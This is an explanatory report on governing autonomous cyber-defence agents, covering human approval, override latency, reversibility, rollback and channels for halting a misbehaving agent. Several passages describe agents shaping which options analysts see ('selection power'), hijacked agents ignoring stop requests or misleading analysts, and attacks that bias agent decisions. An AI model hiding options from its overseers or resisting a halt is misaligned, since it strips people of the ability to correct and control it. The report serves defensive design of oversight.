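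An external check should make the final decision on each action a cyber-defence agent proposes, since attackers write much of what the agent reads. The prompt should still include the rules, because an agent that knows them will propose fewer forbidden actions and the check will cause fewer delays. Deterministic code should enforce any rule that can be stated exactly, such as a cap on isolations or a protected list. A judge or a gate can handle the rest, and its mistakes will do less harm because the fixed limits still apply.

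Even an external check can assess only the actions an agent chooses to propose. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) call the ability to decide which options others see "selection power" in *Towards Selection as Power*. For example, an agent might ask an analyst to choose between isolating a server and doing nothing, without mentioning the milder option of slowing the server's file traffic. Both proposed options could comply with every rule, and the analyst would not know about the third.

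The proposed remedy is to have a fixed program, rather than the agent, list the options. The agent then scores them, and another fixed program selects one, partly at random. This gave only partial protection in simulated financial tasks, where attacks still biased the outcome in 45% of attempts with every safeguard switched on, mostly by manipulating the scores. A SOC could adopt just the fixed list of options. Its playbooks already list the possible responses to most kinds of incident, so the governance layer could attach that list to each proposal and show the analyst any milder option that the agent left out.

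## Human approval and supervision, and the time they need

An analyst who can see every permitted response still needs time to choose one, and the attack continues in the meantime. People can intervene before the agent acts, while it acts or afterwards. The later they intervene, the less they delay the response, but the less harm they can prevent.

### Forms of oversight

| Form | What the person sees | What the person can change | Time available |
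|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A proposal, its evidence and its likely effects | Approve, refuse or alter it | As long as the attack allows |
| Dual approval | The same proposal, sent to two people | Either person can stop it | The same, but the slower answer sets the pace |
| Supervision with override | Actions as the agent takes them | Stop later steps, reverse earlier ones | Seconds or minutes |
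| Review afterwards | A record of the action and its result | The agent's future limits, and any action still in force | Hours or days |
| Authority granted in advance | A proposed policy and test results, but no live incident | What the agent may do, where and for how long | Weeks |

An approval request is only as useful as the information it shows. Kang and colleagues want it to show the possible actions, the machines and accounts they would affect, whether they fall inside the Security ODD, and how uncertain the agent is. They also want it to show what the playbook will do, whether staff can undo it and how to override it. If the request concerned a payroll clerk's laptop, an analyst could take this in within a minute or two.

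The same screen might not have helped in the migration incident, because it would have shown mass renaming on an important server and a confident proposal to isolate it, but nothing about the migration. Approval helps most when the person has information the agent lacks, so the screen should also show the change calendar and the server owner's phone number.

An approval system also needs a rule for what the agent does when nobody answers. The agent can keep waiting, act once a deadline passes, or take a milder step such as slowing the server's file traffic. Acting at the deadline turns the approval into a veto, which offers little protection if the on-call analyst is asleep.

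Kang and colleagues require approval from both the SOC supervisor and the person in charge of identity and access management to revoke credentials across a whole organisation. Choosing people with different jobs is sensible because, in their lockout scenario, the identity manager is more likely than the supervisor to have known about the clock drift.

Dual approval reduces errors only if the two people judge proposals independently. Suppose each accepts 20% of bad proposals and answers within ten minutes 90% of the time. If they act independently, both will accept only 4% of bad proposals, but both will answer within ten minutes only 81% of the time. If the second approver copies the first, the error rate stays at 20% despite the extra delay.

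A supervisor with an override can rarely prevent an agent's first step, but designers can give her time to stop later ones by putting the serious steps last and adding a pause before them. In the migration incident, a two-minute pause before the agent froze the service account might have let a supervisor prevent the freeze, although the customers' service would already have been down.

When an agent acts often, people can review only a sample of its actions afterwards. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a month and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 5% will find one mistake on average and has about a 36% chance of finding none. It makes more sense to review every action on important machines and sample the rest.

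People who grant authority in advance have plenty of time but must imagine the incidents the agent might face. Shadow mode makes this easier by having the agent propose responses to real incidents without carrying them out, so that staff can compare its proposals with what they did themselves. Kang and colleagues include evidence from shadow mode among their due-care conditions. If staff judged nine of 300 proposed isolations to be wrong, the person granting the authority would have a useful estimate of the error rate. The test would still miss situations that did not arise during it, such as a large migration.

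### The chance that someone can intervene

An organisation can have an override button and nobody able to press it in time. Kang and colleagues therefore define an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within τ_O, given control state s at time t

Here τ_O is the time limit for an override. The probability depends on t because a full team of analysts on a weekday afternoon can respond faster than one person at home on a Sunday night.

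Operators choose τ_O, for example by dividing the largest loss they will accept from a mistake by the mistake's cost per minute. Suppose an organisation will accept a loss of £200. If a wrongly isolated machine costs £20 a minute, a person has ten minutes to intervene. If an organisation-wide lockout costs £500 a minute, they have 24 seconds. Nobody can read an alert, understand it and reverse a lockout in that time, so a lockout needs approval beforehand.

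Kang and colleagues would estimate P_int from acknowledgement logs, the availability of the override channels, and confirmation that someone is on call. An acknowledgement log records when an alert went out and when somebody responded. It takes almost no effort to keep, but it understates how long people need to intervene, because tapping "seen" on a phone takes less time than understanding the alert, logging in and overriding the agent.

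A drill can time the whole sequence. For example, a tester can have the agent isolate a spare machine unnecessarily and measure how long the on-call analyst takes to override it. Suppose analysts succeed within the time limit in 34 of 40 drills. The estimated success rate is 85%, but with so few drills the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 94%. The rate may also differ between shifts. If analysts succeeded in 19 of 20 daytime drills and 15 of 20 night drills, the estimates would be 95% for days and 75% for nights.

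The framework also measures override latency, the time a person takes to override the agent. To pass the oversight test, an organisation's 95th-percentile latency must be within τ_O. Unanswered alerts have to count as infinitely late, because otherwise the result can make oversight look better than it is. Suppose 100 alerts called for an override, and analysts dealt with 80 of them within five minutes but never answered the other 20. The 95th percentile of the 80 recorded times is at most five minutes, even though P_int is only 80%.

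Drills can also mislead if everyone knows when they will happen. Kang and colleagues ask for override rehearsals on a "published cadence". Publishing how often drills take place is reasonable, but the dates should not be announced in advance.

In the paper's accountability formula, a low P_int increases the deploying organisation's responsibility. Even when P_int is high, an override may come too late to prevent harm. Customers lost their service in the migration incident, although it passes the paper's illustrative oversight test.

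### Acting first or asking first

Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on what each minute costs. The earlier rule, p × L > (1 − p) × C, treated the damage from waiting and the cost of a mistake as lump sums. With each written as a cost per minute multiplied by a number of minutes, acting first is better when:

p × v × T > (1 − p) × c × R

As before, p is the chance that the alert is real. v is the damage per minute of delay, T is the time approval takes, c is the harm per minute of a wrongful action, and R is the time it takes to undo that action.

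Suppose there is a 70% chance that an alert is real, a real attack does £10 of damage a minute, approval takes 15 minutes and undoing a mistaken response takes 10 minutes. Waiting for approval costs 0.7 × 10 × 15 = £105 on average. If wrongly isolating one machine costs £20 a minute, acting before approval costs 0.3 × 20 × 10 = £60 on average, so the agent should act. If the response is an organisation-wide lockout that costs £500 a minute when wrong, acting before approval costs £1,500 on average, so the agent should ask for approval first.

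| | Isolate one machine | Lock out the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting 15 minutes | £105 | £105 |
| Expected cost of acting first | £60 | £1,500 |
| Approval time above which acting first is better | 8.6 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Value of p above which acting first is better | 57% | 97% |

The table compares two responses to the same attack, so v is £10 in both columns. A lockout is more plausible as a response to a much larger attack. If the attack did more than about £143 of damage a minute, acting first would be better even for the lockout.

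R must cover the whole interruption, including the time before anyone notices the mistake. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to look at a request for approval will probably need about as long to look at an action the agent has already taken. With another ten minutes to reconnect the machine, R is 25 minutes. Acting first then costs £150, so asking is better even for a single machine. An R of ten minutes is realistic only if something reveals the mistake sooner, such as an automatic check or a call from the machine's user.

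If nobody will look at either kind of alert for six hours, waiting costs £2,520 and acting first costs £2,220, so the agent should isolate the machine without waiting. Both costs are also a good reason to pay for a night shift.

A milder step can cost less than either option. Suppose slowing the machine's traffic reduces the damage from £10 to £2 a minute and costs legitimate users £1 a minute. If the agent does this immediately and then waits 15 minutes for approval, the expected cost is 0.7 × 2 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 × 15 = £25.50. This works only when the milder step slows the attack, so it would be useless against an intruder who needs to copy only one small file.

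### When reviewers are wrong

These calculations assume that reviewers always decide correctly. Let h be the chance that a reviewer accepts a justified response, f the chance that she accepts an unjustified one, and M the extra minutes an attack continues after a wrongful refusal. Acting first is then better when:

p × v × [T + (1 − h) × M] > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × c × R

A perfect reviewer has h = 1 and f = 0, which gives the original formula. Both kinds of error make asking for approval less worthwhile. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of justified responses and each refusal gives the attacker another hour, the cost of asking rises from £105 to £147.

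For the lockout, wrongful acceptance matters more. Approval is worthwhile there because a good reviewer prevents an expected loss of £1,500, while the wait costs £105. If she accepts more than 93% of unjustified lockouts, she prevents less than £105 of loss, and the organisation would be better off without the approval step. Repairing the step, or taking lockouts away from the agent, would be better still.

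Anthropic's paid testers let about 86% of planted dangerous commands through. At that rate, a 15-minute approval costing £105 would save £204 on average. SOC analysts deciding whether to lock out a whole organisation would have more training than these testers and more reason to worry. The test is evidence that human approval can fail badly, but its 86% rate is a poor estimate of how often approval fails in a SOC.

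Alert fatigue and automation bias can cause such errors. In alert fatigue, people who see many alerts, most of them false, respond more slowly or start dismissing alerts without checking them properly, which increases T and reduces h. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, which increases f.

A good agent makes automation bias harder to detect. If 95% of its proposals are right, an analyst who approves everything without reading it will be right 95% of the time and respond very quickly. An organisation can test for this bias by planting wrong proposals in the queue, provided that the system discards them before acting, even if an analyst approves them. If an analyst rejects 18 of 20 planted proposals, her estimated f is 10%, though with so few trials it could plausibly be as high as 32%.

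Better explanations may help people supervise agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, argues that operators must understand why an agent acted in order to judge whether to intervene. It cites a review that found explainability especially important for trust between people and AI systems.

But trust is useful only when the agent is reliable. In the migration incident, the agent could have cited the mass renaming to support its wrong conclusion, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong conclusion increases f. Showing the analyst the evidence before the recommendation might reduce this effect, though it would take some extra time.

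Distrust causes errors too, because analysts who have seen one wrongful lockout might refuse the next justified one. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which an AI decision that people considered unethical damaged their trust in both the agent and the organisation using it. They also suggest that agents could reduce the mistakes people make under stress. This is plausible for a tired analyst, but only if the agent has the information she would have had when rested.

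### How fast attackers move

The time available for approval depends on how fast the attacker moves. Security companies often measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first break-in and the move to another machine. *Μόλις 29 λεπτά χρειάζονται οι hackers για να κινηθούν*, a Greek article in European Business Review, gives an average of 29 minutes. A 15-minute approval would use about half of that, not counting the time needed to detect the break-in.

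AI agents can change tactics in under a minute. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. After defences blocked its first attempt, the attacking agent took 29 seconds to try another route to the domain controller, the server that manages logins on a Windows network. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five credential hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse.

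In such a case, damage does not build up at the steady rate the formula assumes. Suppose the stolen credentials add £5,000 of damage after 17 minutes. With p at 0.7 and the ordinary damage still £10 a minute, a 15-minute approval costs £105 on average. Waiting for a second approver could extend the approval to 20 minutes, which would raise the average cost to £3,640.

An attacker who changed tactics every 29 seconds could try about 30 routes during a single 15-minute approval. This is a problem for any system in which people approve one action at a time. An analyst could instead approve a set of responses to the whole incident, such as letting the agent isolate up to ten office machines that the intruder reaches in the next hour.

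CrowdStrike sells defences against these attacks, and its report covers only four attackers. It could study them because they had left their tools in openly accessible directories, so more careful attackers may behave differently. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time as a measure, and Columbus finds no agreement on what should replace it. One proposed replacement, timing each stage of an attack separately, would suit an approval system well because each response could have its own deadline.

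Other reports also describe attacks that take minutes. Microsoft warned in October that AI had cut the time an attack takes after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes complete intrusions within minutes and says the company tracked 26 attackers using agents in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Dotterrer and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025, when Anthropic detected someone using its model Claude to break into several networks with little human direction.

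Such attacks appear to have increased recently. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that agents could find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

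According to the same NCSC post, the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them, and the tools are noisy enough to detect easily. Early detection gives people more time to decide, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

Most attacks may still move at human speed. The security company Rapid7 reports that human operators drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt agents. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that AI has not brought a "sea change for practical defense". Both companies sell security products, but they have no obvious reason to play down the threat. Rapid7 also reports that attackers exploit serious vulnerabilities within three days on average. That figure bears on how quickly organisations must install patches, but it is little guide to how long an analyst has once an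 intruder is inside.

A 15-minute approval will therefore be quick enough for many attacks but too slow for the fastest. Since nobody knows at the start how fast an attack will be, it seems sensible to let the agent take minor, reversible steps immediately and ask for approval before taking any others.

### Deciding each action or setting authority in advance

In the September 2026 NCSC blog post *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers do. Attackers' problems are largely technical, such as whether they have an exploit for a particular vulnerability. Software can easily check whether an exploit worked.

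Defence often has no such clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems. As Martin reports, Chismon gives the example of a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to work remotely. A defender's failed attempt can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker's may do nothing. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

His point about success applies to the migration incident. Isolating the server would have stopped the suspicious activity, just as defeating ransomware would. An agent that judged its work by that result would have learned to treat the isolation as correct.

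Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses of automation, such as having AI summarise intelligence about attackers, and to judge riskier ones by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach, impact and criticality correspond roughly to c in the formula, and reversibility to R, while a less predictable action makes both harder to estimate. Isolating a spare laptop is low-risk on all five factors, so there seems little reason for a person to weigh each case.

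The number of decisions is another problem. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that human approval is not always advisable. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask for approval twice a day and each request takes three minutes to consider. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, which is more than 12 people could do in eight-hour shifts. If the organisation employs only three reviewers, they will have about 40 seconds for each request and may stop reading the requests.

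Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that safe operation sometimes requires action sooner than any number of people could judge or authorise it, a problem they call the "governance latency gap". Their main example is an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, while official procedures take minutes or longer. Changing the screens or on-call arrangements could not make human approval fast enough.

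Under the proposal, people would declare an "autonomy envelope" beforehand. It lists the actions the agent may take, the equipment it must not touch, how long its actions may last unless a person renews them, and what it should do if its sensors fail. In the grid example, the agent may isolate parts of the network and filter traffic. It may not alter protection relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment, except under emergency authority. It must also escalate before taking an action that would come close to a safety margin.

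If a response must take milliseconds, that is a convincing reason to set authority in advance, but a weaker reason to give an agent discretion. A fixed rule that isolates a substation can act just as fast, and by the paper's definition it is ordinary automation. Agents built on language models may even be too slow, since the CyberOps-Bots planner alone took about a third of a second per decision. The better reason to use an agent is that attacks vary too much for fixed rules. Many of those attacks leave more than a few milliseconds to respond.

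Chismon disagrees with Yazdinejad and colleagues mainly about whether a person must decide on an action at the time to be answerable for it. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept that moving the decision to the design stage spreads responsibility among designers, vendors and operators, so that after an incident nobody may be able to name the person who isolated the network. Naming one accountable person for each workflow, as Zeltser's table does, reduces this problem. The head of server operations could then answer for every automatic isolation of a server, much as she would for a decision by her night shift.

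The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing Cyber Shield, a system that would use "red" agents to find weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against attacks. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would not necessarily need human intervention, but they would work within parameters set in advance by their owners, government bodies or regulators. Planned functions include sharing information between organisations and automatically blocking known malicious websites across the country.

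The NCSC justifies Cyber Shield by pointing to the speed of AI-enabled attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the agency says that AI lets attackers do in minutes some work that once took weeks, and it expects fully autonomous attacks soon. Chismon says that agentic defence is not ready to rely on and that making its actions safe enough is an unsolved problem, on which the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda. The two positions are compatible if Cyber Shield is a long-term goal and Chismon's post describes the present.

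At national scale, a correct block could protect thousands of organisations at once, but a mistaken one could cut them all off from a legitimate supplier, so both v and c increase. If they grow by the same factor, the formula gives the same answer as before, even though a single error is now a national incident. Blocking websites already known to be malicious is a good place to start because p is high and a block is easy to lift.

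Cyber Shield's critics mostly welcome the idea but doubt that organisations can use it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from reaching machine speed, and that public bodies may struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked who would act on the weaknesses that the agents find. These objections are serious because removing a 15-minute approval will make almost no difference if an organisation takes three weeks to install a patch.

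Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, another security company, pointed out that most breaches result from basic failures such as weak passwords and poor monitoring. This is a good reason to fix the basics first, but it does not count against faster containment, since an intruder who guesses a weak password can also move quickly once inside. Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which tests organisations' defences, agreed about the basics but said that security teams could not wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before adapting.

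Dotterrer and colleagues argue that these difficulties reinforce one another. They use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly. Unreliable and opaque agents make operators distrustful, so organisations delay using them. Without that experience, policymakers cannot write good rules, and the lack of rules further discourages use. Attackers adopt the same technology without these delays, which leaves defenders less time to solve the problem.

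The account is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement. Four researchers at a US military institute developed it in weekly meetings over three months, drawing on published work and their own experience. They did not measure the size of the gap. Their cycle also looks easier to break than they suggest, because an organisation does not have to trust an agent with everything at once. It could run unannounced drills and review every mistake while letting the agent isolate spare laptops for six months. It would have its own figures for p, T and R before deciding whether to let the agent isolate a server.

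## Reversing an action and stopping the agent

The case for letting an agent act without approval depends heavily on R, the time it takes to undo a mistake. If R is ten minutes, the user of a wrongly isolated laptop loses ten minutes of work. If nobody can undo the action, the harm may never end, so a person should nearly always approve it first. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) applies this as a general rule by requiring more evidence and independent review before less repairable actions.

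Reversible actions can still do serious harm. If an agent locks hospital staff out of their systems for an hour, the hospital can fully restore access, but patients may suffer lasting harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore treats reversibility separately from severity. An agent needs limits on both how irreversible and how severe its actions can be.

### Restoring the system and repairing the harm

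The table lists some common responses, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Response | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a machine's traffic | Remove the limit | Requests that timed out |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Missed orders, interrupted jobs |
| Revoke a credential | Issue a new one | Failures in every program that stored the old one |
| Wipe a machine | Restore a backup | Loss of newer files and of evidence about the intruder |
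| Disclose data | Impossible | Copies that other people hold |

An agent can disclose data while defending a system, for example by uploading a suspicious contract to a public malware-scanning site. Deleting the upload does not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

Designers disagree about whether isolating a machine is reversible. Kang and colleagues use quarantining one machine as their standard example of a reversible action. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) also lets its agent take only reversible steps by itself, but it classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible and requires a person to approve it. Kang and colleagues are right that the machine itself can be restored, since reconnecting it may take a single command. The stricter label makes more sense for a server whose customers will have gone elsewhere by the time it is reconnected.

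Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Isolating a spare laptop can meet all three. On a strict reading, isolating a customer-facing server does not meet the third if a customer has noticed that the website is down.

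The five-level scale runs from R0, for reading only, to R4, which includes any intended disclosure to outsiders. Applying it takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools with an AI's help, he agreed with the draft rating for only 75 and raised it for 67. An organisation should expect similar disagreements when it rates its own responses, and it is safer to default to the stricter rating.

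In the migration incident, reconnecting the server would restore the service but not recover lost orders or finish the interrupted migration. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus "compensation actions", such as refunding a customer, for effects that have already happened.

A single score for reversibility can hide these differences. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes an agent for repairing server faults that acts alone only if its rollback confidence is high enough:

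rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B is how much of the system the action could affect, and B_max is the largest B among the options for that incident. The score r, between 0 and 1, is how easily someone can undo that type of action. Based on 30 past recoveries, r is 0.90 for restoring an old configuration, 0.45 for limiting traffic and 0.10 for a restart.

The weakness is that B_max depends on which other actions the agent could take. Suppose an agent could limit traffic for 500 users. If that is its only option, B equals B_max and the confidence is 0.45. If it could also limit traffic for 5,000 users, the confidence for the same 500-user action rises to 0.945. A fixed maximum, such as the organisation's total number of users, would avoid this.

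### What a rollback needs

Kang and colleagues require a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action, and a documented fallback that minimises risk for every high-impact one. The playbook has to specify the preconditions, dependencies, permissions, recovery order and final checks. For the migration incident, the procedure might be:

1. Before isolating anything, save the server's firewall rules and the service account's permissions, and confirm that both copies are readable.
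2. Before reversing anything, have an analyst rule out ransomware and check whether anyone has changed those settings since.
3. Unfreeze the service account, then reconnect the server. In the opposite order, the application would come back online unable to sign in to the systems it depends on.
4. Place a test order to confirm that customers can use the service.
5. If this takes more than ten minutes, call the head of server operations.

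The agent also ended the open sessions, which nobody can restore. Users can sign in again, but they may have lost unsaved work.

If the copy in step 1 fails, the action is no longer safely reversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, it then returns to its stricter class, so the agent would probably have to ask for approval.

The check for later changes in step 2 is easy to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edits to files. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text but erased anything a colleague had added since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Similarly, if an analyst has blocked a real attacker's address since the isolation, restoring the old firewall rules would let that attacker back in, so the rollback should remove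 only the agent's own change.

Some systems roll back changes automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network-management agent that saves each device's configuration and restores it if checks fail or the device's health deteriorates after a change. This works well for maintenance, but isolation is supposed to make a machine unreachable, so a simple health check would reverse every isolation, including the correct ones. An attacker could also overload a machine to trigger the rollback.

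Lifting containment too early can be as damaging as imposing it wrongly. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen password hash keeps working until someone resets the password, even after every other trace of the attack has gone. The paper treats an automatic reset as unsafe for a Windows network's main administrator account, because services and scheduled tasks across the network may have stored the old password and nobody can reliably list them all. The agent can block the account's network logins and later lift the block, but it can only advise a person to reset the password. If it lifts the block before the reset, the attacker can get back in.

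The agent also needs a record of what it has blocked. BlueSTAR, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gives the model a history of the last 30 detection cycles. Older blocks drop out of that history, so the system keeps a separate table of every isolation and login block still in force. Operators should be able to read such a table without the agent, since they may need to lift the blocks after stopping it.

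Kang and colleagues measure recovery completion time from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. If a rehearsal of the rollback fails or exceeds its time budget, the agent loses its authority to automatically take the action it reverses until the procedure passes a new test. Recovery completion time leaves out the time before anyone notices the mistake. A rollback that takes eight minutes would meet a ten-minute budget even if customers had already been without the service for an hour.

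Vallabhaneni and colleagues have the agent write a rollback script for each action it proposes, and an analyst can run that script with one click. This is convenient, but nobody has tested a script that the agent wrote a few seconds ago. A script tested in advance for each type of action, with the machine's name filled in when needed, would be more reliable.

Operators may also have to roll back the agent, for instance if a new model starts isolating healthy machines. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating a rollback as an informal instruction to restore an old prompt. Besides the old prompt, operators may need the earlier configuration, the matching versions of the agent's tools and a copy of its memory.

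### The CrowdStrike outage

The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, though not caused by an autonomous agent, shows how widely security software can disrupt service and how long recovery can take after the vendor withdraws a faulty update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the cause was a configuration update for its sensor, the program that watches each customer's machine for attacks. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and reverted it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

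CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update made the sensor look for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so the sensor read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. An automated validator had passed the update because it was also built for 21 values. An agent's governance layer can fail in the same way if it is built on the same mistaken assumption as the agent.

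Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers recover.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days. Reverting the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but a machine that kept crashing could not easily download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired connection so that it got online sooner, and to use safe mode or the recovery environment if it crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* describes staff restarting devices by hand to delete the faulty file. About 97% of sensors were back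 online by 25 July. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

It also caused losses that a restart could not reverse. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*, the chief executive of Delta Air Lines put the airline's cost at $500 million, including lost revenue, hotels and compensation.

An agent could create the same recovery problem by cutting the connection it needs to reverse its own action, so isolation should leave a protected management connection open. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and reversing the update if problems appear. Organisations can release new versions of an agent in the same way. Staging is less suitable for urgent containment because an attacker may spread during the delay.

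### The organisation-wide lockout

In Kang and colleagues' lockout scenario, clock drift after maintenance leads an agent to revoke a whole organisation's credentials. The agent misdiagnoses the problem and takes an action that is slow to reverse. A user's phone and the server each calculate the one-time code from a shared secret and the current time, so a server whose clock is wrong rejects valid codes.

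The agent mistakes the failed logins for credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other websites, and alerts a person only after the lockout. According to Kang and colleagues, nobody had tested the agent on clock drift, it received no signal about the maintenance, and there was no limit on how many accounts it could affect.

| Control | Likely result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
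| Cap of 20 accounts an hour | 20 people lose access before the agent must ask | Limits the mistake but does not prevent it |
| Maintenance signal | The agent can only advise, or halts | The clock may still be wrong after maintenance ends |
| Clock check | The agent can only advise, or halts | Catches only this cause |
| Approval from the SOC supervisor and the identity manager | No lockout unless both agree | Both may misread the failed logins |
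| No authority to revoke everyone's credentials | No lockout by the agent | A real mass theft of credentials has to wait for people |

The clock check is the most precise of these. A program can compare the server's clock with a trusted source in well under a second, and a large difference would explain the failures. But somebody has to anticipate clock drift to include the check, while dual approval and the loss of authority would also guard against unforeseen causes, such as a faulty update to the login page. Kang and colleagues recommend both, along with checks for maintenance and clock problems. That seems right, since few attacks require an agent to lock out an entire organisation within seconds.

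One of the milder responses that Kang and colleagues suggest is asking users for further proof of identity, but this would not help if the proof were another code that depended on the same clock.

Reversing the lockout would be difficult because the administrators would be locked out too. They would need an emergency account that the agent cannot revoke and that does not use the time-based codes. They should correct the clock before restoring anyone's access, because valid codes would otherwise keep failing and the agent might revoke the new credentials as well.

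Replacing credentials for 5,000 staff would also take about 417 hours of help-desk work, at five minutes per person. If the agent had suspended the accounts instead of revoking their credentials, an administrator could have reactivated them all with one command. Designers should prefer suspension wherever it would stop the attacker equally well.

### Channels for stopping the agent

If an agent keeps making the same mistake, reversing its actions one by one is not enough. Boboila and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, read raw security logs during a live attack on a test network, and recorded its chosen actions without carrying them out. Of 469 actions, 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine and only 18 were correct. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no correct choices in a sample of 20. When ordinary software first condensed the logs into a short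 report, GPT-4o-mini chose four actions, all correct.

An agent that isolates its own machine could also cut off the console that people would use to stop it. Kang and colleagues therefore require at least two independent channels for a halt. For example, an analyst might use the SOC console, while the network team could separately disable the credentials of the component that carries out the agent's actions. These channels are not independent if both teams sign in with the same one-time codes, because a lockout would disable both.

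Each channel should remove the agent's ability to act, because a hijacked agent could ignore a request to stop. Kang and colleagues also say that a halt must reduce the agent's authority without opening a new route for attackers. An emergency account that can only disable the agent meets this condition much better than one that controls the whole network.

Some researchers doubt that people should intervene during a response. Kott compares a cyber-defence agent to a self-driving car that is already avoiding a pedestrian, where a passenger who grabs the wheel will probably make things worse. He proposes that supervisors adjust the agent's goals and limits while it keeps running, though he allows for a fail-safe mode and, in exceptional cases, self-destruction.

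Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2022), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, also emphasise the agent's design. They warn that autonomous defence can cause functional, safety, security, ethical or moral harm, and focus on managing this risk through how the agent learns, the feedback its algorithms receive, and the constraints on those algorithms. These measures can make a harmful action less likely, but they cannot reverse one the agent has already taken, such as isolating a server.

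The car analogy is a good argument against taking over a complicated response halfway through. It is a weaker argument against halting the agent, because an analyst can see that the agent is disconnecting healthy servers even if she couldn't defend the network as quickly herself. She still needs to know which steps the agent has completed, since stopping between two of them could leave a server reconnected but its service account frozen.

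### Stopping the defender during an attack

Stopping a cyber-defence agent may help an intruder, whereas a factory can usually make a faulty robot safe by cutting its power. An attacker might even create false alarms to make the operators lose patience and switch the agent off.

Shutting the agent down completely stops its mistakes immediately but also stops its detection and containment of attacks. It makes sense when an attacker controls the agent, or when the agent is doing more damage than the attack. Another system should then take over basic monitoring.

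In advice-only operation, the agent provides analysis and people make the decisions. This suits an agent that has lost access to its change calendar, but every response has to wait for an analyst's decision. It is a poor choice if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent's advice could steer the analyst away from the intrusion.

The third option is to keep a reduced set of bounded responses. A separate program might still slow suspicious traffic or isolate one office laptop at a time, using fixed rules that do not depend on the agent's model. BlueSTAR's rules similarly keep running if the language model becomes unavailable.

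Boboila and colleagues ran seven attacks against such rules alone and against the full system. The rules alone fully contained three attacks that left clear signs, including one on a water tank's controls. In two others, which used stolen administrator credentials, the rules alone protected none of the five files, while the full system protected all of them. These results suggest that fixed rules are much better than nothing, but that a skilled attacker could still gain a lot from disabling the model. The experiments did not attack the defender itself or switch the model off partway through, so they probably understate the difficulty of a real halt.

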